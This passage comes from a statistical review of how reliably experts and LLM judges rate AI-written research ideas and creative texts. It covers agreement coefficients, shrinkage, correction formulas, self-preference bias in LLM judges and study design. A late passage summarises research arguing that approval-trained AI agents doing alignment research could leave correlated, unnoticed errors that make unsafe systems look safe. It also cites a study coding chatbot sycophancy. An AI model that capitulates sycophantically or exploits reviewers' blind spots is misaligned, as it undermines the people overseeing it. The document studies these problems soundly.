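A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of reliability can differ. In Si and colleagues' study, real differences between ideas made up 14% of the variation in novelty scores, and reviewers' severity made up 27%. Both would mostly stay the same if the reviewers rated the ideas again. If those reviewers were as consistent over time as the Duke researchers were about originality (0.60), another 19% would come from lasting personal reactions to particular ideas and the remaining 40% from momentary noise. Lasting differences between reviewers (27% plus 19%) and noise would then contribute about equally to their disagreement. The calculation combines two very different studies, but it suggests that both noise and personal standards matter.

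Of the eight qualities in the Duke study, applicability and clarity had the most weight in researchers' overall judgements of an idea, followed by explicitness, effectiveness, originality and implementability. These weights did not change significantly between the two rounds. However, the analysis estimated one set of weights for the whole group, so individual researchers' priorities could have changed in opposite directions without affecting the average.

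The evidence that standards drifted is weaker than the evidence that individual scores were inconsistent. On average, scores for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01. An AI system had used the researchers' first ratings to help choose the second set of AI ideas, which scored 0.29 points higher than the first. After subtracting the change in each researcher's score for the repeated idea, Zhang and colleagues found no improvement and concluded that the gain had been temporary. But the adjusted interval ran from −0.77 to 0.45, so it doesn't rule out a real gain of 0.29.

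### Why some studies report high agreement

*Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) reports a Cohen's κ of 0.83, one of the highest figures for AI research ideas. The researchers gave computer-science papers to GPT-4 and Claude-2 and asked for follow-up ideas. The papers' authors then judged the 460 ideas. For 20% of the ideas, two authors of the same paper gave ratings.

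Coauthors have read much of the same earlier work and have usually discussed what to do next, so they probably compared each idea with the same things. This makes them well informed, but their agreement doesn't show that an outside expert would give the same scores. The questions were also fairly easy. The coauthors rated novelty on a five-point scale but chose between only two answers for relevance and feasibility.

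The paper reports one κ for the three questions and doesn't explain how Kumar and colleagues combined them. If they put all the answers into a single table, κ would be inflated. Two authors would never confuse "relevant" with "very novel", because those answers belong to different questions, but avoiding that confusion would raise κ. Two authors who answered every question at random, choosing each answer at about the reported rate, would reach a κ of about 0.52.

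The same paper reports a κ of 0.94 for a different task, in which two trained doctoral students marked the sentences in papers that proposed future research. The students could usually find the answer in the text. The team also removed papers that caused conflict or confusion before calculating κ, which makes high agreement much easier to reach.

A small sample can also produce a high κ. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two experts compared AI-written research proposals with matched reference proposals. They agreed on which was more original in 13 of 15 cases, giving a κ of 0.77. Each additional disagreement would have lowered κ by about 0.12, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 1. One of the three models had only eight billion parameters and no extra training to follow instructions, so some of its proposals may have been easy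 to beat.

*Ideation Arena* has a much larger sample, with 3,888 comparisons reviewed by at least two experts. It reports an α of about 0.60 on all five criteria, including overall quality, where the experts agreed only 56.8% of the time. These figures seem inconsistent, because an α of 0.60 normally requires about 80% agreement when experts choose each of two options equally often. Ties probably explain the difference. Experts could declare a tie, which the study counted as half a vote for each idea, and α can treat a tie against a preference as a smaller disagreement than two opposite preferences. If so, the experts seldom had opposite preferences, but they often disagreed about whether one idea was better than the other.

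## What low agreement limits

When experts agree poorly, their scores can still show that one group of ideas is better than another, but they are a weak guide to which single idea is best.

### Picking out single ideas

An idea with a very high score probably had some luck with its raters. The best estimate of its true score therefore lies between the observed score and the average for all ideas. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage:

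estimated true score = average + R × (observed score − average)

Here R is the reliability of the observed score. The score stays as it is if R is 1, and every idea gets the same estimate if R is 0.

For the research ideas in Si and colleagues' study, the average novelty score was about 5.2 out of 10, and Yu and colleagues put the reliability of an idea's average score at 0.415. If these averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2, the highest of 98 would be about 8.2, three points above the mean. The estimate of that idea's true score would be 5.2 + 0.415 × 3.0, or about 6.4, with a 95% chance that the true score lies between 5.3 and 7.6. The chance that the true score is 8.2 or higher would be below 1 in 500.

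The 95% interval for the reliability runs from 0.113 to 0.605, which would put the top idea's estimated score anywhere from 5.5 to 7.0. The estimate also depends on which average the score is shrunk towards. AI ideas had the higher average, so with the same reliability, an AI idea scored 8.2 would shrink to 6.7 and a human idea with the same score to 6.2. Using separate averages makes sense for prediction, but a funding panel could reasonably refuse to mark an idea down because of who wrote it.

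Choosing the top-rated idea is still much better than choosing at random. On average, its true lead over the other ideas is √R times the lead of the idea that is actually best.

| Scores | Reliability | Share of an idea's lead that is probably real | Gain from picking the top-rated idea, compared with perfect ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility of equation ideas, one expert | 0.12 | 12% | 35% |
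| Feasibility of research ideas, two to four reviewers | 0.22 | 22% | 47% |
| Novelty of research ideas, two to four reviewers | 0.42 | 42% | 64% |
| Originality of equation ideas, six experts | 0.82 | 82% | 91% |

A company could use ratings like the reviewers' novelty scores to draw up a shortlist, but would find it harder to justify using them to name a winner or reject an idea just below a cut-off.

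### Comparing groups of texts

Rating errors do less harm to group averages because they partly cancel out. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, relied on this in an experiment with 148 teams of three students. Each team had 40 minutes to combine two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map, into new products. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to five conditions. Some teams could use a language model only in the first 15 minutes, while searching for ideas, and others only in the next 15 minutes, while selecting and developing them. The remaining teams had the model throughout, not at all, or early with a warning not to rely on it too much.

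Four raters scored every proposal without knowing which team wrote it or what schedule that team had. Their average score had a reliability of only 0.44, which implies about 0.16 for a single rater. Even so, teams with early access scored 4.88 out of 7 for creativity and teams with late access scored 4.52, a difference of 0.36 points (95% interval 0.06 to 0.65).

The low reliability doesn't undermine this result, because the raters' random errors were unrelated to the schedules. Each rater also scored every submission, so a strict rater lowered every group's scores equally. When Huang and colleagues left out any one of the four raters, the difference stayed between 0.30 and 0.42.

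Noisy ratings did make the experiment less precise. If the teams' scores were about as reliable as those of single proposals, the margin of error was about 1.5 times (1/√0.44) what perfect ratings would have given. Making up for that would take about 2.3 times as many teams. The evidence is also not overwhelming. After adjustment for all eight comparisons between schedules, the p-value was 0.048 by the method the researchers had chosen in advance, and 0.086 or 0.107 by stricter ones.

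Results that show no difference need more caution. Teams with late access to the model scored 0.13 points higher than teams without it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.43). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.46. The upper end is close to the 0.49-point gain from early access, so late access might have helped almost as much, and the experiment could have missed it.

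### Errors that favour one group

Averaging ratings reduces rater error only if the errors are unrelated to whether a human or an AI wrote the text. Suppose AI and human texts are equally good, but raters recognize 40% of the AI texts and take one point off each of those. The AI average drops by 0.4 points, however many texts and raters the study has.

Agreement coefficients can't detect a bias that all raters share, because a shared error counts as agreement. Suppose half the texts in a study are by AI and every rater takes a point off each of them. If the variance of the true scores is 0.5 and the variance of each rater's other errors is 1.5, the shared deduction raises the reliability of a single rater from 0.25 to 0.33. If only half the raters make the deduction, agreement falls, but the comparison between AI and human texts is still biased.

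Reidsma and Carletta (2008) showed in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that a machine-learning program can tolerate reliability well below the customary 0.8 if the disagreement between raters looks like random noise. But if the disagreement follows a pattern, the program can learn that pattern as if it were real, and its measured performance then looks better than it is.

Whether raters recognize AI text depends on who they are. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to identify AI-written self-presentations and were right only 50–52% of the time. It also cites evidence that people who use language models for writing every day identify AI-written non-fiction very accurately. Experts who volunteer to rate AI text may well include many of these people, so removing the author's name may not hide the source.

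A rater is biased against AI text if they score it lower than they would score the same words written by a person. But raters can also mark down recognizable AI text for real faults. The trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study avoided excerpts with an obvious AI style, but they also objected to clichés, which are a fault in anyone's prose.

Some evidence suggests that this deduction can be small. Huang and colleagues found no sign that submissions with more AI-derived text got lower ratings than others on the same schedule. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave nearly the same average to physics essays by people and by AI (66.2 and 66.4). The second result is weaker evidence, because the averages would also match if the AI essays were better and the markers had penalized them.

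### Correlations with expert scores

Random errors pull correlations towards zero. They don't change how two sets of true scores vary together, but they spread out the observed scores, multiplying each standard deviation by 1/√R. A correlation is the shared variation divided by both standard deviations, so

r_observed = r_true × √(R_x × R_y)

where R_x and R_y are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores.

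Low agreement between raters can put a low limit on how well any LLM judge can do. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares LLM judges with workers' ratings, the workers' average ratings for each occupation had a reliability of only 0.093. If the assumptions of the square-root formula hold, even an error-free judge would correlate with those averages at about √0.093, or 0.30. For broader families of occupations, the reliability was 0.731, which raises the limit to 0.85. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) gives a way to estimate the limit when raters' scores are noisier for some items than for others.

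Researchers can also rearrange the formula to estimate r_true by dividing the observed correlation by √(R_x × R_y). The reanalysis of Si and colleagues' data shows how unstable this correction can be. Yu and colleagues built a judge that searches for earlier papers and uses three language models to assess how much of an idea's method researchers have already applied to the same task. Its novelty scores correlated at 0.391 with the experts' average scores for the 98 ideas. The table shows this correlation corrected for noise in the experts' scores but not in the judge's.

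| Reliability of the experts' average scores | Highest correlation a perfect judge could reach | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.113 (lower end of the interval) | 0.34 | 1.16 |
| 0.415 (estimate) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 0.605 (upper end of the interval) | 0.78 | 0.50 |

A correlation of 1.16 is impossible. The data are therefore consistent both with a judge that shares about half of its ranking with the experts' true scores and with one that ranks ideas almost exactly as those scores do. Even if the reliability were exactly 0.415, sampling error in the 0.391 means the corrected value could be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.85. The 0.391 may also be too high, since Yu and colleagues used the same ideas to choose how the judge would search for papers.

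For feasibility, LLM judges' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.33 to 0.38, slightly lower than for novelty. Correcting for the experts' reliability, which was only 0.219, raises these correlations to between 0.70 and 0.81. These corrected values are higher than those for novelty only because the experts agreed less about feasibility. The interval for that reliability also includes negative values, for which the correction formula is undefined. Yu and colleagues sensibly left these correlations uncorrected.

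Spangher and colleagues also found that one version of the correction gave values above 1 in 42% of resamples of their peer-review data, although the less reliable measure had a reliability of about 0.66. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) caps such values at 1, but this can make a badly estimated correlation look perfect. *Measured or Real?* (2026) proposes a better rule, which is to make no correction if a test can't distinguish either reliability from zero, and otherwise to prefer a correction that is too small to one that is too large. The feasibility scores would probably fail that test. For novelty, the same caution would favour a figure near 0.50.

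### A fair human baseline

Studies of LLM judges often compare the judge's agreement with the experts' average score to the experts' agreement with one another. This comparison favours the judge, because an average contains less noise than one person's scores and is easier to agree with. A higher figure for the judge therefore doesn't show that it outperforms the experts.

Suppose one expert's reliability is 0.25 and the panel has three members, so that the reliability of its average is 0.50.

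| Who is compared | Formula | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | r | 0.25 |
| One expert with the average of three others | √(r × R) | 0.35 |
| Another panel of three with this panel | R | 0.50 |
| A perfect judge with this panel | √R | 0.71 |

A judge that correlates with the panel's average at 0.30 is worse than a typical expert, who would correlate with the same kind of average at 0.35. The experts' correlation of 0.25 with one another is not a fair comparison for the judge, because it is between individuals, not with an average.

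Researchers can measure this baseline directly by comparing each expert's scores with the average of the other experts' scores. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of second-language speech, tested the formula with 80 raters. For fluency, the reliability was 0.371 for one rater and 0.979 for the whole panel. From these values, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between a single rater and the panel, and the measured correlation was 0.62. A perfect scoring program could reach a correlation of 0.99 with the panel, so calling either the single-rater figure or this one "the human ceiling" without explanation would be confusing.

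*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses a held-out rater as the human baseline but mistakenly treats the panel's ICC as the upper limit for an ideal model. The limit is the square root of the ICC, so if the panel's ICC is 0.44, an ideal model could reach a correlation of 0.66 with the panel.

When Yu and colleagues averaged their novelty judge's scores over three runs, the scores correlated with the experts' at 0.407, almost the same as the 0.415 expected from another panel of the same size. But the interval for the difference runs from −0.30 to 0.25, and they don't claim that the judge is equivalent to human reviewers.

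### How current LLM judges compare

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied the held-out baseline to three sets of software ratings. In one set, nine computer-science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The language model Mistral Large had an α of 0.28 with the students' median score, higher than the students' α of 0.23 with one another. But a held-out student reached 0.40, so the model did worse than the baseline, although the difference was not significant with so few pieces of code.

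Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did no better overall. All three scored significantly below the held-out human on each of the three sets. Some of the gap may come from how harshly or leniently the models rate, because α counts it as disagreement when a model ranks the texts correctly but rates them all too high. Two systems that combine several AI judgements did better on readability, with values of 0.52 and 0.46, which were statistically indistinguishable from the human baseline.

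Even a held-out baseline can mislead when researchers look only at the most disputed texts. On the code summaries whose adequacy people disputed most, GPT-4-turbo had an α of 0.41 to 0.45 with the median score, while held-out humans were close to zero. But when He and colleagues put a human in the model's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to pick the disputed summaries, the human led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Selecting texts because certain raters disagree about them lowers those raters' measured agreement, so any rater whose scores weren't used in the selection looks better by comparison.

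The best recent result for research ideas comes from *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, December 2026), in which three experts scored 72 AI-written ideas on six criteria, including importance, novelty and soundness. The average correlation between experts was 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, correlated with the experts at 0.59. It matched them on every criterion except soundness. The weakest of the five judges tested, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43.

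With 72 ideas, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so the difference between 0.59 and 0.57 is well within sampling error. The comparison is fair if GPT-6 Astra's 0.59 is an average of its correlations with individual experts. If 0.59 is its correlation with the experts' mean score, a typical expert would reach about 0.67 on the same measure, and GPT-6 Astra would be somewhat worse than an expert.

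The experts and the model may also have responded to the same superficial cues. The researchers removed the names of the systems that produced the ideas but didn't rewrite the ideas in a common format. In a separate test, they expanded short ideas into full plans without changing the core idea. For one system, the LLM judges' average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, which suggests that detail alone can raise a score.

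GPT-6 Astra had also written all 72 ideas. If it gave each of its own ideas an extra point, the correlation would stay the same, but a study that used its ratings to compare AI ideas with human ones could still get the wrong answer.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found a bias of this kind in a different LLM judge. Human raters and the judge scored 100 human-written stories and 100 stories by five language models on a five-point scale, without knowing the source.

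| Quality | Human raters: human → AI stories | LLM judge: human → AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 → 3.27 | 4.90 → 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 → 3.18 | 4.20 → 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 → 3.07 | 4.77 → 4.90 |

The human raters found no significant difference on any of these three qualities. The judge favoured the AI stories on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story a 5 for creativity. Averaging its scores over more runs would not remove this preference. The bias can also run the other way, as in the physics study, where the AI markers usually gave AI-written essays lower marks.

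A judge can rank texts much as experts do and still miss the effect that a study is meant to measure. Huang and colleagues had ten language models score the teams' proposals, and the models' average correlated with the human panel's at 0.61. If the human scores had a reliability of 0.44, a perfect judge could reach only 0.66, so 0.61 is close to the limit. But the models' scores showed no benefit from early rather than late access to the model (−0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 for the human raters). Both the models and the human raters scored teams with access higher than teams without it, which probably explains part of the high correlation.

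The human raters also lowered their scores more for each extra proposal in a submission, and late-access teams submitted more proposals, but this explains only a small part of the difference. There is no independent measure of how good the products were, so the human panel isn't necessarily right about the timing either. There is also no independent measure of the research ideas that GPT-6 Astra scored, since nobody carried them out.

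### Disputed scores in training and research

Expert scores can also become training data, with each score used as the right answer. A score that experts dispute is therefore a weak target. He et al. propose weighting items by expert agreement when testing judges. If three experts give a text 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, their scores differ from one another by 2.67 points on average, while a score picked at random differs from theirs by only 1.73. The experts are further from one another than from a random score, so the text gets a weight of zero. A text with three 5s gets a weight of 2.

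Commit messages are the notes that programmers write to explain a change in code. On one criterion for these messages, the most disputed half would have only 17% of the weight. Training with the same weights would remove a lot of noise, but the model would also learn less about borderline cases.

The patterned disagreement that Reidsma and Carletta described is a greater danger than random noise. If one strict expert scored all the medical ideas in a dataset, a model trained on those scores could learn to rate medical ideas as poor. It would then look accurate when tested against the same expert's scores.

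Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, raise a related concern about using AI agents for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. They separate crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, where reasonable experts may disagree. Their main worry is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. They count writing as a fuzzy task that people can supervise well enough.

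One argument is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Reviewers share some biases, and AI agents share training data, so the remaining errors are likely to be related. Ten papers might each suggest that a new model is safe but all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

This argument is about future systems and includes no measurement of how often such errors would occur. Human research has undetected errors too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, but later work often corrects them. The researchers think errors in alignment research may not be corrected in time, because they might be discovered only after developers had released a dangerous system. They see two possible solutions, both with unsolved problems. One is to train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. The other is to split a hard judgement into parts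 that people can check.

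## Designs that make expert ratings more reliable

Researchers can raise agreement by changing the scale, the question or how they assign texts to experts. Some of these changes reduce noise, but others raise κ without making the scores more accurate, because they settle beforehand a point the experts would have disagreed on.

### Defined scales and practice rounds

The most common design is a rubric, a scoring guide that describes each level of the scale, preferably with an example text for each. The raters score some practice texts separately, compare results and point out wording in the rubric that they understood differently. The researchers then revise the rubric, finalize it and start the main rating with new texts.

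Explaining the rubric without practice may achieve little. In *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026), eight judges heard an explanation of each criterion but didn't practise together or discuss example cases before scoring 72 drawings. The average of all eight judges had a reliability of 0.16 for one half of the drawings and 0.21 for the other, which implies 0.02 to 0.03 for a single judge. The study had no second panel that practised first, so it can't show that practice would have helped. The judges were also a mixed group of four professors and four students.

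Experts can also approve of the same rubrics and still grade differently. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three trained graders wrote their own rubrics and scored answers to business-school cases. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores they gave were within ten percentage points of each other, yet the graders later found all the automatically generated rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable.

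Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, report a large improvement after a revision, though in a task unrelated to creativity. Three coders read conversations in which a user pressed a chatbot to change its position without offering new evidence. If the chatbot gave way, the coders decided whether it had a good reason ("principled"), had simply capitulated or was somewhere in between. In a pilot with 30 conversations, κ for this decision was 0.52, below the team's minimum of 0.7. The team made three changes:

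- Coders had to quote the chatbot's words to support a "principled" label.
- Unclear cases counted as capitulation.
- A new category took borderline cases between "capitulation" and "mixed".

On 60 conversations coded with the new rubric, κ was 0.74.

The new rules probably improved agreement by less than the 0.22 gain in κ suggests. κ also rose for two other judgements that none of the three changes concerned, from 0.71 to 0.78 and from 0.68 to 0.81, so practice or an easier set of conversations may explain part of the improvement. The samples are also small. If chance agreement was about 0.4, McHugh's approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 0.5 for the gain.

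The rule about unclear cases raises agreement without improving judgement, because two coders who can't tell why a chatbot changed its position now give the same answer. The rule also lowers the share of changes coded as "principled", which was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure is therefore a lower bound, although the paper calls it an upper bound. A creativity study could raise its κ in the same way by counting every unclear idea as "not novel". If the AI ideas were vaguer than the human ones, this would lower their novelty scores more.

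Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used language models as raters to test whether consensus makes ratings more accurate. A model split each rubric into clauses, and the researchers identified the clauses on which five LLM judges disagreed most. The model then rewrote those clauses, adding examples where suitable ones existed. For news summaries, α among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, a gain of 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect.

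However, the judges' scores came no closer to those of human experts. Their rank correlation with the experts' average scores changed by −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, of medical conversations and chat dialogues, the rewriting produced no clear gain in either kind of agreement. The judges had settled on a shared reading of the rubric that was no closer to the experts' reading, and a human panel that revises its own rubric could do the same. Researchers can check for this by asking a second panel, which took no part in the revision, to score some of the texts.

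Practice also takes expert time and uses up texts. It changes what the study measures too, because once raters are trained, their ratings no longer reflect what experts in the field would think unprompted. The Consensual Assessment Technique excludes training for that reason.

### Narrower questions

Another approach replaces a broad judgement with a question that has a checkable answer. *IdeaAMBIG* asks whether a competent programmer could build a proposed method from its description without guessing about anything central. A description fails if two competent people could make different choices that would change the method, and nothing shows which choice the author intended. A description doesn't fail for leaving out routine settings.

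Annotators also sorted each gap into one of three types (ambiguity, incompleteness or inconsistency) and one of ten finer categories. The guide covers what does and doesn't belong in each category and how to choose between similar ones. For example, a gap is a conflict if a paper and its code describe different network designs, but an omission if neither describes the design.

Agreement on the ten categories was 0.92 on real examples and 0.85 on synthetic ones, about as high as for readiness (κ of 0.84 to 0.92). Reviewers had discarded candidate examples that were still ambiguous after discussion, which probably raised agreement.

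The researchers examined 24 AI ideas from Si and colleagues' follow-up study and confirmed a gap of this kind in seven. In a separate test with 20 descriptions, code written by a language model matched the intended method in 30% of cases when the description had a gap, and in 90% when the researchers supplied the missing detail. *IdeaAMBIG* deliberately does not assess whether an idea is novel, valuable or likely to work.

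Narrow questions don't always produce high agreement. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two annotators read 100 peer-review comments that seemed to dispute a paper's novelty. κ was 0.62 for whether the reviewer really was disputing it, but only 0.47 for whether the earlier paper listed beside the comment was the one the reviewer meant, even though that question seems factual.

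Even a simple checklist item can be ambiguous. One item in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) required the body of a guide cane to "have sections that are a white color". An annotator took this to mean at least two white sections, but the rubric's designer had meant any white at all.

Dividing creativity into parts has had modest results. In *CLIN* (2026), five annotators scored short Persian literary texts on qualities that each had a written description. The reliability of their average score ranged from 0.40 for originality to 0.56 for elaboration, and was 0.49 for overall creativity. These figures imply a reliability of only 0.12 to 0.20 for a single annotator. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors graded students' research proposals on 36 criteria and agreed least on those about motivation, approach and methodology, which require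 the grader to judge the idea itself.

A checklist for creativity has a more serious drawback, because someone has to decide beforehand what counts as creative. A story told entirely through a library's overdue notices might fail tests for dialogue and for characters' inner lives, yet be the most original story in the set. Stories earn points only for the kinds of originality the checklist's designer foresaw. The checklist also fixes how much each quality counts, so one extraordinary feature may earn the same single point as one adequate feature. Once developers know the items, they can train a model to satisfy them.

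Checklists are best for questions such as whether an idea names its data or repeats a known method. Researchers who want to use a checklist to measure creativity can also collect an overall creativity rating and report how closely the two correlate. A weak correlation would mean either that the checklist misses some aspect of creativity or that the overall ratings are too noisy to show whether it does.

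### Comparisons instead of scores

Asking experts which of two texts is better removes differences in severity, since a strict expert and a lenient one can prefer the same text. Researchers usually turn the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text, or each system that writes texts, a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

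Two texts of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a text whose strength is 1 higher than the other's has about a 73% chance. The strengths are fitted to best match all the recorded choices, so two texts can be ranked even if nobody compared them directly, as long as other comparisons connect them.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, used this method to compare research proposals by four language models. Each model wrote one proposal for each of 200 sets of related papers, which made 1,200 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. In 250 pairs, it changed its preference or declared at least one tie. Human raters may also favour the first or second text, so a study should at least randomize the order.

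GPT-5.2 had a strength of 1.26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.74. The difference of 0.52 corresponds to a 63% chance of winning. In their 200 direct comparisons, GPT-5.2 won 90 and lost 38, and 72 had no consistent winner. Counting half of those 72 as wins gives 126 out of 200, which is also 63%. (The paper describes the strengths as based only on pairs with a consistent winner, but the printed values fit the results only if the other pairs count as half a win for each side.)

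Three senior computer-science students then judged 90 of the pairs without knowing which model wrote which text. They had first practised on other cases, and the researchers had then made the scoring levels more concrete. α for their choices was still only 0.24. If ties were rare and choices evenly divided, any two students would have agreed about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The students' choices still produced the same ranking as the AI judge's. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the pairs, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always ranked above GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The order within the top two and within the bottom two is much less certain. About 12% of the resamples reversed both orders at once, so if the two reversals were independent and equally likely, each happened about a third of the time. The 90 judgements per student were enough to separate the top two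 models from the bottom two, but not to separate the best two from each other.

The α of 0.24 is far below the κ of 0.77 that two experts reached in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, but those experts rated only 15 pairs, which were probably easier to judge. The study's LLM judge rated the reference proposal, which was based on a funded project, as more original about 88% of the time against one of the three models and 97% against another. Wang and colleagues compared four capable models that all answered in the same six-part format, so fewer of their students' comparisons had an obvious winner.

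Pairwise choice therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, as the organizers of the patent-idea contest also found before they switched to scores. An expert also has to read two texts for each judgement, and the result doesn't show whether both were bad. A full comparison of 100 ideas would take 4,950 pairs, although an incomplete design with ten comparisons per idea needs only 500. Four systems make six pairs per topic, so ranking systems this way takes much less work than ranking individual ideas.

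### More texts or more raters

A study that can afford 300 ratings for each source, one AI and one human, can spread them over many texts or concentrate them on a few. Suppose the true scores of the texts from one source have a variance of 1 and a single rater's reliability is 0.30. The variance of one rater's errors is then 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. With n texts and k raters per text, the standard error of the source's average is

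√[(1 + 2.33/k) / n]

The table compares three ways to use the 300 ratings. The third column shows the chance of finding a significant difference if one source is truly better by 0.4, and the last column shows how far above average the top-rated text's true score would be. Both columns assume that scores follow a bell curve and that raters' errors are independent.

| Texts × raters | Standard error of the average | Chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 | Reliability of one text's score | True lead of the top-rated text |
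|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 0.105 | 77% | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| 100 × 3 | 0.133 | 56% | 0.56 | 1.9 |
| 50 × 6 | 0.167 | 40% | 0.72 | 1.9 |

For comparing sources, 300 texts with one rating each is the best design. Extra raters reduce the rating error but not the error from sampling texts. Even with unlimited raters, a study of 50 texts would have a standard error of 0.141, which is larger than that from 300 texts with one rating each.

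The ranking of these designs changes if the aim is to judge individual texts, because six raters per text give far more dependable scores than one. For finding a single excellent idea, 100 texts with three raters each and 50 texts with six raters each work almost equally well. The larger pool contains better ideas, but the smaller panel is worse at recognizing them.

Researchers cannot calculate agreement if each text has only one rating. A compromise is to give 200 texts one rating and 50 texts two. This raises the standard error only slightly, to 0.111, and the 50 shared texts give a rough estimate of reliability (0.30 plus or minus about 0.25).

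A model can easily write another 200 ideas, but each human idea in Si and colleagues' study took a researcher up to ten days. When texts take that long to write, adding raters may be the only practical improvement.

### Assigning and presenting the texts

Having every expert score every text, as Huang and colleagues did, protects best against differences in severity. This was practical with four raters and short proposals, but it is usually impossible with longer texts. The next best design is to give each expert texts from every source and let the assignments overlap.

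Suppose 12 experts each score 15 ideas, so that 60 ideas get three scores each. The researchers could form four fixed panels of three, but then a low average might mean either a strict panel or a weak batch of ideas. If they instead vary which experts are grouped together from idea to idea, any two experts will have two or three ideas in common on average, and a statistical model can use this overlap to estimate each expert's severity. Mixing only takes some planning, but the estimates will be rough with so few ideas in common per pair.

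Hiding the source requires giving AI and human texts the same format and similar lengths, as well as removing names. Asking raters to guess each text's source at the end can show whether the blinding worked. Rewriting all the texts in one style, as Si and colleagues did, removes many clues, but it would be a mistake in a study of fiction, where style is part of what raters judge.

Wang and colleagues devised a test of whether a judge responds to style or content. For each quality they wanted to test, they made one version of each of 20 proposals with a subtle defect, such as a measurement that couldn't settle the question, and another with harmless changes in wording. The AI judge rated every original as tied with its harmless rewrite, and preferred the original to the defective version in 54% to 78% of comparisons, depending on the quality. Human panels could take the same test, but the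 materials are hard to prepare. The team had to replace some of the edits for 8 of the 20 proposals, and two automated checks agreed only 66% of the time on which quality a defect affected.

A simpler check is to hide a few deliberately poor texts among the real ones. In the same study, the students recognized the poor texts in 11 of 12 judgements, so carelessness is unlikely to explain much of their disagreement.

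### Independent scores, repeats and unreliable labels

Experts should finish scoring before they discuss anything. Liu, Zhao and colleagues did not let their two annotators discuss any of the 100 peer-review comments until both had finished. A third annotator, who had not seen their answers, then judged the 63 comments on which they had disagreed about anything, and the majority decided. This takes more work than a discussion, but it prevents a confident colleague from swaying the result.

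Raters can still discuss their scores afterwards to find mistakes or produce a final label, but agreement should be calculated from the scores they gave before the discussion. *IdeaAMBIG* similarly had annotators make their own judgements before seeing an existing answer. They first listed up to three gaps they saw in a description, then saw the recorded gap and judged whether it was the main one. If they had seen it first, they might have simply accepted it.

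Having experts rate a few texts again after some weeks, as in the Duke study, helps separate each expert's lasting standards from momentary noise. Five repeats per expert add little work, but each one takes the place of a new text the expert could have rated.

Some labels remain unreliable whatever the design. Liu and colleagues also asked annotators to classify the novelty dispute in each comment, for example as a duplicate or a small increment. The annotators agreed on 52 of 100 comments (κ = 0.40), and the team dropped the label. In the same check, only 40 of the 100 automatically collected cases were sound, meaning that the dispute was genuine and the earlier paper was the right one. The team reported separate results for the sound cases it could use.

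Before dropping any ratings, researchers should check the raw agreement, because a low κ may be only a prevalence effect. Dropping a whole criterion is honest if the paper reports the omission along with the κ. Removing only the texts on which experts disagreed is much riskier, because κ then describes the easy texts rather than the full set.

### Measuring outcomes

Researchers can answer some questions without expert opinion by constructing cases with known answers or waiting for later evidence. Liu, Zhao and colleagues built two sets of proposals to test automatic novelty checks. For the first, they used a language model to disguise 95 published papers as 380 new proposals, which were certainly not novel if the original papers counted as earlier work. The second contained 400 AI-generated ideas, each with at least one contribution that was absent from the earlier papers the researchers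 checked but appeared in later ones.

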